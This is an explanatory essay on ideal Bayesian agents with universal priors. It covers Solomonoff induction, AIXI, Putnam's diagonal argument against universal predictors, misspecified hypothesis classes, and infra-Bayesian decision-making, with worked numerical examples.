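# Paradoxes of Ideal Bayesian Agents with Universal Priors

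## What a Bayesian agent with a universal prior is

A Bayesian agent with a universal prior is a mathematical model of ideal learning and decision-making. The agent starts with a probability for every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has unlimited time and memory. Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined it with a theory of planning and called the resulting agent AIXI.

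Nobody can run AIXI, and researchers mostly use it as a yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, which is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score by definition. But the requirements of this ideal sometimes conflict, especially when the agent has to reason about mathematics, about agents as powerful as itself, or about its own choices. Most of the ideal's parts are older than AIXI and fairly ordinary.

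### Coherent probabilities and Bayes' rule

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree and express each degree of belief, called a credence, as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, every tautology has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose that anyone with credence q in a claim will pay 100q dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* imagines an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She pays 75 dollars for a ticket on A and 30 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she is certain to lose 5 dollars. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch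 book. Every violation of the axioms exposes the agent to one. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no finite set of bets at coherent odds guarantees a loss.

The Dutch book argument has gaps. An agent can refuse to bet, and it would be guaranteed a gain if the bookmaker took the other side of the same bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises a difficulty that matters more for the ideal agent. If coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, anyone unsure about a complicated theorem is incoherent, even though no general procedure exists for telling which sentences are logical truths. The standard model avoids this difficulty by simply assuming that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

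Coherence governs credences at one moment. Bayes' rule governs how they change. For a hypothesis h and new evidence e,

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

In effect, the agent drops every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, which preserves their relative odds. This rule does not determine which prior the agent starts with. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, an agent with one coherent prior will become more confident that the next raven is black, while an agent with another will become less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept both priors, but Solomonoff wanted a prior that would work in practically any situation.

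### The mixture and its two guarantees

Take the plainest learning problem there is. An agent sees a string of bits one at a time and must give a probability for the next bit. A hypothesis $\mu_i$ assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string x. The agent's hypothesis class is the collection of hypotheses to which it gives a positive prior weight $w(i)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. To predict, it uses the weighted average of them all, the mixture:

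$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

The mixture's probability that bit b comes after x is $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$, which already incorporates Bayes' rule. Suppose the class holds only a fair coin and a source that emits only 1s, with weight 1/2 each. The string 111 has probability 1/8 under the coin and 1 under the constant source, so the mixture gives it 9/16. The mixture gives 1111 a probability of 17/32, so the probability that a fourth 1 follows 111 is (17/32)/(9/16) = 17/18. Updating the weights explicitly gives the same result. After 111, the constant source has posterior probability 8/9 and the coin has 1/9, and 8/9 plus half of 1/9 is 17/18.

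How much does the agent lose by spreading its bets like this? Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures the cost by logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came pays $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is nothing if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and a great deal after a confident mistake. Adding up losses along a string amounts to multiplying the conditional probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole string. So the total loss of hypothesis i on x is $-\log_2\mu_i(x)$, and the total loss of the mixture is $-\log_2\xi(x)$. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, which means that $\xi(x)\ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms,

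$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2\mu_i(x)\bigr)\;\le\;-\log_2 w(i).$$

If a hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 20 bits, however long the string runs. Over a million predictions, the average excess is at most 0.00002 bits per prediction. If the hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the true next bit a probability of one half or less no more than 20 times.

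The derivation makes no assumption about where the string comes from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picked it. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the AI safety research organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), describes the hypotheses as experts and the weights as the agent's trust in them. Each time an expert does better than the agent, the agent trusts that expert more, so it ends up copying a consistently better expert before it has lost much. The weakness is that the bound is relative. If all the experts predict badly, an agent that stays within 20 bits of one of them may still predict badly.

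The Bayesian convergence theorem has a stronger conclusion but needs a stronger premise. It assumes that the source of the data is one of the hypotheses in the class, a condition called realizability. Then, with probability 1 according to that source, the mixture's predictions converge to the source's probabilities. The theorem permits failure on exceptional strings that together have probability zero, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. The result follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Without realizability, the logarithmic bound still holds, but the agent's posterior may oscillate forever.

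### Programs, coin flips and Solomonoff's prior

Realizability is easier to believe when the class is wider. Solomonoff's class contains everything computable, a notion that Alan Turing made precise. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited memory tape. By the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, some Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. A program $p$ is a finite string of bits for the universal machine, and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. All programs can be listed one after another, so a mixture can give each one a positive weight.

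Now let fair coin flips supply the input. The universal machine U reads the flips from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, never erasing any. (Computer scientists call such a machine monotone.) The chance that the flips begin with one particular program p is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

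The star stands for any continuation, and the sum runs over minimal programs, those with no shorter prefix that would also produce the required output. If some 20-bit program prints an endless sequence, M gives every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, so a predictor that uses M loses at most 20 bits over the whole sequence. This is the earlier bound, with program length determining the weight.

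The reason is that M is itself a mixture. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that the opening flips select a machine, which then uses the remaining flips as a source of randomness. It is as if one drew a set of probabilistic laws at random, favoring those with short descriptions, and then let those laws generate the data. The mixture therefore dominates every hypothesis in its class, meaning that for each hypothesis $\nu$ there is a constant $c>0$ such that $M(x)\ge c\,\nu(x)$ for all strings x. This property makes the prior universal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that it is also stronger than what convergence theorems of the Blackwell–Dubins type usually require.

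Predictions from the universal prior $M$ converge quickly to the true probabilities. Let $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source $\mu$, be the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives Solomonoff's bound on the total prediction error, which is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, averaged over the strings that $\mu$ might produce and summed over all time. This total is at most $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a source whose shortest program is 20 bits long, the bound is about 7 plus the constant. The constant, $K$ and $M$ all depend on the choice of universal machine.

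Some programs print a few bits x and then compute forever without printing another. They contribute to the probability of x but not to that of x0 or x1, so $M(x0)+M(x1)<M(x)$. For example, if x has probability 0.50, x0 and x1 might have probabilities 0.30 and 0.15, a shortfall of 0.05. A probability assignment that allows such shortfalls is called a semimeasure, and it is a measure if the probabilities of the two continuations always add up to that of x. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in order to exclude them. Allowing shortfalls is also part of how Solomonoff and Levin got a class that contains its own universal mixture, which a diagonal argument shows is impossible for the class of computable measures.

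Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two readings, in which it is either the chance that the sequence ends or a defect in the predictor. Sterkenburg doubts that either reading is the real reason for having semimeasures and regards them as mainly a formal necessity. But for an agent that cares about future reward, it matters whether a 5 per cent leak is a 5 per cent chance that the sequence ends. Normalisation removes the leak by rescaling the probabilities of the two continuations so that none is missing. As Jan Leike shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this preserves the ratio between them but makes the prior harder to compute.

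A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision. M is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever some p produces x. The running total rises towards M(x), but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is, because another short program may print x after a trillion steps. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. The predictions $M(xb)/M(x)$ are harder to compute. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate of their ratio can rise and then fall. It converges, which makes the predictions limit-computable, but a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one.

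Defenders of the theory take comfort that one can at least approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg's reply, which seems to me hard to answer, is that a forecaster who must make a prediction today has to stop the approximation at some point, and any computable rule for when to stop turns the method into an ordinary computable predictor, without the universal guarantee.

### AIXI

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent changes what it will see next. In Hutter's model the two sides take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. An environment is now a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) fits the whole agent on one line:

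$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\bigl[r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every environment program $q$ that would output exactly the given observations and rewards in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. This is Solomonoff's prior with actions as an extra input. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that conflict with its history. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final cycle $m$, the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. At each cycle, the sum averages over what the environment might do, and the maximum picks the agent's best action, assuming that it will keep choosing well. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

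Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and two programs fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Action A earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, and action B earns the reverse. A scores $2^{-10}$, four times B's score of $2^{-12}$, so AIXI chooses A. If B's reward under the longer program were 5 instead of 1, AIXI would choose B, even though it would still give that program only a one-in-five chance of being right.

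AIXI assigns probabilities to what its environment will do, but not to its own actions, because it chooses those. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game who presses buttons from outside the game and never suspects that the game is simulating them.

The agent's universal prior guarantees less about its actions than about its predictions. AIXI earns the highest expected reward as judged by its own prior, but this is nearly true by definition. Hutter also shows that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He illustrates the limits of these guarantees with two environments. In the first, an initial action of 0 leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1, and an initial action of 1 leads to hell, where there is never any reward. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Whichever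 action the agent picks first, in one of these environments it loses all future reward before it can learn which environment it is in. A predictor doesn't face this problem because its mistakes don't change the data it sees later. Researchers conjectured that AIXI would at least come to act optimally in each computable environment along the path it actually takes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false for some choices of universal prior.

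AIXI is also harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the exact agent, with an infinite discounted future and Hutter's original definition of value, is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that it is difficult to determine whether two actions have exactly equal value, even though choosing between tied actions is trivial. The other is that the original definition conditions on the interaction lasting forever. An agent that uses a different definition of value and only has to come within a small margin ε of the best action is limit-computable. Because the exact agent is harder to compute than the environments in its own hypothesis class, a world that contains a second AIXI may not belong to that class.

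### Contradictions, lapsed guarantees and strange verdicts

People use the word "paradox" for three kinds of problem with this model, and it is useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies.

Sometimes the assumptions contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no mapmaker, however clever, can draw an accurate map. The contradiction can be resolved only by giving up one of the assumptions.

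A lapsed guarantee is a milder problem, in which the assumptions are consistent but the premise of some theorem is false in the case at hand, so the good behaviour it would guarantee may not appear. The remedy is a wider hypothesis class or a theorem with a weaker premise. Demski and Garrabrant point out that realizability can cause either kind of problem. In ordinary machine learning, it may be unrealistic but can be assumed without contradiction. When players all try to predict and outwit one another, assuming it may be inconsistent.

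Finally, a coherent agent can reach a conclusion that looks absurd even when every theorem holds. The toy case above hints at this, because if the reward under the longer program can grow without limit, some reward will be large enough to outweigh the program's improbability. No proof settles whether we should give up the model or the intuition.

Someone who builds such an agent has to make a series of decisions, and each can bring on trouble of its own. In order, they are:

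1. Choose the hypotheses that the agent can learn.
2. Choose the weight of each hypothesis, and with it a universal machine.
3. Add mathematics, and with it probabilities for statements that the agent has neither proved nor refuted.
4. Let the agent hold beliefs about its own beliefs.
5. Add other agents of equal power, which predict the agent while it predicts them.
6. Place the agent inside the world it reasons about, and decide whether it should predict its own actions or, like AIXI, leave them out.
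7. Let it act on all this, including on very improbable hypotheses that involve enormous stakes or hidden agents.

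## Choosing the hypotheses the agent can learn

A Bayesian agent can learn a pattern only if its hypothesis class covers it, which seems a good reason to include every pattern that a computer could produce. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find fixed rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He thought such rules should eventually pick up any computable pattern, since human scientists could. He also thought somebody should be able to follow the rules, which by the Church–Turing thesis means they should be computable. A predictor of bits meets both requirements if its probability for the correct next bit converges to 1 on every computable sequence and a program can calculate that probability.

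No predictor meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. At each step, run the predictor on the sequence so far and write down a bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2, choosing 0 if there is a tie. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. These instructions amount to a program, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct bit more than 1/2, so it never learns the sequence, and its log loss is at least one bit at every step. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, it can make do with a bit whose probability is at most 0.51, and the predictor still fails.)

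Laplace's rule of succession makes a good victim. After n bits, k of them 1s, the rule gives probability (k+1)/(n+2) to another 1. The procedure starts like this:

| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit written | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

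Whenever the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, the procedure writes a 0. Laplace's rule then gives 0 the higher probability, so the procedure writes a 1, which makes the counts equal again. The result is 0101..., about the simplest pattern after a constant one, and Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every step. After 1,000 steps it has lost about 1,005 bits, while a program that alternates between 0 and 1 has lost none.

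Laplace's rule ignores the order of the bits, but repairing it does not solve the problem, because every computable predictor has a bad sequence of its own. Suppose we give half the weight to the alternating sequence and half to Laplace's rule. The repaired predictor gives an initial 0 a probability of 3/4, so the procedure writes a 1. That bit rules out the alternating sequence, and the procedure goes on to produce 10010101..., on which the repaired predictor does no better than Laplace's rule.

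Putnam believed that another method could do what Carnap's could not. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method always uses the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, points out that if a program generates the proposals, the method will miss some computable pattern. No program can generate a supply that includes every computable pattern, so a method that relies on such a supply is uncomputable as a whole. The same holds for a Bayesian whose hypothesis class comes from outside, so the limit Putnam found applies to prediction in general, not just to Bayesianism.

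Carnap instead accepted a narrower class of hypotheses. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law that refers to absolute positions, such as one on which exactly the prime-numbered objects are red, and he was content with rules that could not learn such laws. Solomonoff kept the wide class and accepted a rule that is not fully computable.

### The escape to semimeasures and its limit

The trick is easiest to see with ordinary functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be computable and return an answer for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can list them all. If programs that run forever on some inputs are also allowed, a program can list them all by writing out every possible set of instructions.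 The function $g$ is then on the list, say as $f_k$. If program $k$ returned an answer on input $k$, that answer would satisfy $f_k(k)=f_k(k)+1$, which is impossible, so program $k$ never returns an answer on input $k$.

Solomonoff and Levin did the same with probabilities. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but one can list all the monotone machines, including those that stop printing, and these correspond to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The mixture M, a weighted sum of all these semimeasures, is itself a member of this class and dominates every other member. Putnam's procedure can't be run against M, because it would have to determine which next bit has probability at most 1/2, and the rising estimates of M never show this for certain.

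An agent predicts with the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that this ratio, unlike $M(x)$, is not lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability that the next bit is 1. We could then use it to build a sequence, starting with a run of 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so after a long enough run the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. We can find such a run by checking longer and longer runs in parallel until the program's estimate for one of them exceeds 1/2. The estimate only rises, so this confirms that the probability is above 1/2. We then write a 0, add 1s until the program again confirms a probability above 1/2, write another 0, and continue in this way. The sequence is computable, so the predictor should converge on it. But just before every 0 it gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, so the assumed program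 cannot exist.

Putnam's original construction still applies if we admit all limit-computable predictors and look for the best of those. A procedure with an oracle for the halting problem, which correctly answers whether a given program eventually stops, can carry out the construction against any limit-computable predictor, and the sequence it writes is itself limit-computable. A stronger oracle allows both stronger predictors and harder sequences. Sterkenburg concludes that no level of this hierarchy contains a universal predictor for its own level.

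### The prior as an ideal to approximate

How bad this is for Solomonoff's theory depends on what "universal" means. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes reliability, which is doing well whatever process generates the data, from optimality, which is doing about as well as any other possible method. M is reliable on computable sources, but that reliability is universal only if nature is computable, which no one has shown. Optimality requires no assumption about nature, only the plausible claim that people are restricted to computable methods. But although M does about as well as any computable method, it isn't computable itself, so it is not among the methods people could use.

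Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. He argues that M could as easily be said to fail both of Putnam's conditions as to be the best compromise between them, since it is less computable than a method should be and covers stranger sources than necessary. If computability no longer matters, he sees little reason to prefer M to a plain mixture of all computable measures, which leaks no probability.

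Solomonoff defended the prior as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Nobody meets the standard, but we can cap the running time, calculate the prior as well as the cap permits, and then raise the cap. Philosophers defend other norms of ideal rationality similarly. Sterkenburg objects that "approximate the prior" is almost empty advice, because for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a cap that make the predictor count as an approximation. And since no approximation keeps the universal guarantee, two of them may never come to agree. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and we could have given that advice without the mathematics.

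This is convincing as a point about engineering, but it does less damage to the prior as an object of theory. MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to a theorist whose colleague complains that an abstract model would never run. The theorist never meant to run it and wants to understand something that also matters for models that do run. On this view, Putnam's result is a drawback of the ideal, and would be a contradiction only for someone who insisted that the ideal agent be computable.

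### When the truth lies outside the class

Any agent we can build will have a much smaller hypothesis class than Solomonoff's, and will sooner or later meet a source that its class leaves out. Statisticians call such a class misspecified. A small example shows most of what can go wrong. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. The agent has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and initially considers them equally likely.

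Heads is twice as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails the odds are $2^{h-t}$ to 1. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk, which with probability 1 returns to zero infinitely often and also exceeds every bound in both directions. The agent will therefore alternate forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other. It spends little time in between. After 10,000 tosses, the probability that it gives more than 99.9 per cent to one of the two false hypotheses is roughly 93 per cent.

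The agent began with even odds on the two hypotheses, so its probability for heads was the average of 1/3 and 2/3. That average is 1/2, which was the right prediction. The agent then updated correctly on good evidence, and its predictions got worse.

In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2018) considers agents with a richer choice, between a whole range of biases towards heads and the mirror-image range towards tails. If the coin is fair and both ranges stop short of 1/2, the posterior for "biased towards heads" ends up near 0 or near 1, with equal chances of each, although one would hope that perfectly balanced evidence would leave it near 1/2. If the ranges reach 1/2, the posterior is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. These results depend on the symmetry between the hypotheses. When one hypothesis is closer to the truth, in the sense of having a lower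 expected log loss, the posterior settles on that one. For example, an agent choosing between 0.4 and 0.7 for a fair coin will become and remain certain of 0.4, even though it is false.

The logarithmic bound still holds. With weights of 1/2, the agent's total loss is at most one bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But both hypotheses are poor, and over 10,000 tosses the agent typically loses about 800 bits more than someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 each time. The agent is also poorly calibrated, because heads comes up about half the time even during the long stretches when the agent gives it a probability near 2/3. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may all be bad. The coin's bias is one such hidden quantity, and the agent is usually very sure of a wrong value for it.

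Solomonoff's class includes the fair coin, so this example isn't a problem for M, but an uncomputable source can be. In the exchange *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) imagined a being with a more powerful computer who always chooses the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Someone who guesses whichever bit M favours is then wrong every time. Someone who always guesses 0 is right whenever M favours 1. This must happen infinitely often, because otherwise the sequence would end in an endless run of 1s and M would learn to predict them. So even this simple rule beats M by an unlimited number of correct guesses.

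Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that M still does well by log loss. The fair coin is one of M's hypotheses and loses exactly one bit per step. M loses at least one bit per step here, since it never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, but its total loss can exceed the coin's by at most a constant. Its probabilities must therefore approach 1/2, even though every guess is wrong. Both men were right, because they were measuring different things. If the agent has to stake a fixed amount on each guess, the bound on log loss doesn't limit how much it loses.

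Even when the source is in the class, the convergence theorem guarantees success only with probability 1, so the predictor may still fail on some sequences. Hutter and Muchnik showed that a Solomonoff predictor can fail to converge on particular sequences that pass every algorithmic test for fair coin tosses. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends this result to a wider family of computable sources.

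### Acting on a wrong model

Matters are worse for an agent that acts, because its actions determine which evidence it gets. Suppose a shop owner is choosing between a high price, which truly yields an average profit of 1, and a low price, which yields 2. She considers two models. Model A predicts profits of 5 at the high price and 2 at the low price, so she charges the high price when she believes it. Model B predicts 1 and 6, so she charges the low price when she believes that one. At the high price, profits are about 1, which is evidence for B. When she then switches to the low price, profits are about 2, which is evidence for A. She never settles on a price, because each model is accurate only about the price she avoids when she believes it.

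Suppose instead that A predicts 1 for the high price and 0 for the low price, while B predicts 0 and 2. The high price yields about 1, which supports A. Since the high price is the better choice under A, the owner may charge it forever and never discover that the low price earns twice as much.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out the possible outcomes for an agent with two models and two actions. The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a model at random according to its posterior and acting as if that model were true. If one model fits the data better under both actions, belief converges to it. If the models recommend different actions and each fits better than the other under the action it recommends, belief converges to one of them, and chance determines which. If each fits worse than the other under the action it recommends,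 belief fluctuates permanently. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not taking the best action, and it is linear when the average shortfall per round never goes away. Permanent fluctuation always causes linear regret, and so does settling on the wrong action.

Nobody knows how much trouble AIXI would have if the true environment were outside its hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant note that its bound on predictive loss holds whether or not the world is computable, so saying that AIXI assumes a computable world is misleading. But the existing proofs that its actions are good assume that the true environment is in the class, as does the proof that a variant using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal.

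### The box that seems to solve the halting problem

Some people find the restriction to computable hypotheses objectionable in itself. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) describes aliens selling black boxes that they say solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in general. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can, and it is always right, so many people become willing to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its universal prior covers only computable worlds, so it assigns zero probability to the existence of such a box and attributes the sample's record to luck.

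The story makes the prior look worse than it is in one respect, because an agent with this prior quickly comes to expect right answers from the box. Suppose the box answers queries about the first million programs, in order. If we know only how many of them halt, we can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The count takes about 20 bits to write down, so some program not much longer than 20 bits plus a fixed overhead prints all million correct answers. M's total loss on those answers is at most the length of that program. The agent does stay certain that the box will eventually fail on some query, however many it has answered correctly, because M gives zero probability to any single infinite sequence that no program can print.

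A comment under the LessWrong post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* tries to close this loophole. The aliens now sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Because these digits are incompressible, the commenter infers that the prior will give the next digit only a 50 per cent chance of being correct, however many digits people verify. That holds only for an agent that hasn't read the sheet, because one that has can use the short computable rule "each verified digit matches the sheet". If the rule adds 20 bits to a program's length, 30 matches in a row favour it over coin flipping by about a thousand to one.

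The remaining puzzle concerns belief more than prediction. Most people would give a small positive probability to the aliens' claim about the box, and M can't. A prior based on machines with a halting oracle could, but Dai points out that it would rule out boxes that solve the halting problem for those machines. He had earlier proposed weighting worlds by the length of their shortest description in set theory, but that fails for a device that decides every statement of set theory.

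In the 2009 exchange, Dai gave a general argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number not definable in under a dozen words". If someone can define a prior P, then "the first object to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number" is a short description of an object. A prior that favoured everything with a short description would give that object a much higher probability, so P is not such a prior. This is Putnam's argument with definability in place of computability.

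Yudkowsky defended M by arguing that it is only meant to beat computable predictors, and that a human who reasons about uncomputable physics is presumably still a computable reasoner. Demski accepted this but noted that it doesn't justify choosing M in particular, since other uncomputable distributions dominate M.

### Infra-Bayesianism

If no class is wide enough, one can try to let each hypothesis specify less. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took this approach when they introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real source is anywhere in the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of just one recommended action and leave the results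 of all other actions unconstrained. Realizability then requires only that some hypothesis be correct about the part it describes.

Within a set, the agent has no probabilities, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each policy π by the worst member of the set and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[\text{reward}].$$

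In the fair coin example, the set Ψ could contain every probability of heads from 1/3 to 2/3. Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads. The earlier Bayesian agent, during one of the periods when it is nearly certain that the probability of heads is 2/3, would buy the ticket for 60 cents and lose 10 cents on average. The infra-Bayesian agent values the ticket at 33 cents, so it would decline at that price. But it would also decline at 45 cents and miss an average gain of 5 cents.

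If the agent simply updated each distribution and took the new worst case, it might abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the update rule prevents this. Each member of the set has a scale λ and an offset b as well as a distribution μ, and it assigns a reward function f the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. When an observation rules out a branch of the future, the agent moves the expected reward on that branch into b instead of discarding it. Suppose that a distribution gave 0.6 to what happened and 0.4 to an alternative in which the plan would have earned 0.5. The scale becomes 0.6 and the offset becomes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the rest of the plan has an expected reward of 0.7, the plan's value is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.62, the same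 as before the observation. (A final rescaling leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.) With only one distribution in the set, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

An agent can also put ordinary prior weights on several sets and learn which of them fits. Aryal and colleagues tested such an agent on a choice between two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that expected 99 per cent of worlds to be risky did equally well, while one that expected 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage over the second Bayesian agent therefore came entirely from that agent's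 badly wrong prior.

When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the right prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to choosing that arm 99 times. Caution can also stop an agent from learning at all. In another of their experiments, an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets the payoff probabilities at every step, within known limits of 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4, and it would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid more a thousand times in a row. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted values would also begin with the second arm.

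The theoretical guarantees are stronger than these small experiments suggest. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves that for natural families of sets, regret grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This regret is measured against the best worst-case value that the true set allows, which may be far below what the agent could have earned in its actual world. She leaves open when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently. Aryal and colleagues' implementation handles only small hypothesis spaces and decisions without lasting consequences, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

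Someone still has to choose the sets. If a set contains every possible environment, then for each action it contains an environment in which that action leads to ruin. All actions then have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

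## Choosing the weight of each hypothesis

Solomonoff's prior weights each hypothesis by the lengths of the programs that produce it, but those lengths depend on which universal machine runs the programs. There are infinitely many such machines, and so infinitely many universal priors. A bad choice of prior adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent lose almost all the reward it might have earned.

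### The invariance theorem and its constant

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, some string of c bits, a translator, makes U treat whatever follows it as a program for V. Every program for V therefore has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer, which gives

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$$

for every string x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. A second translator, usually of a different length, gives the same inequalities with U and V exchanged.

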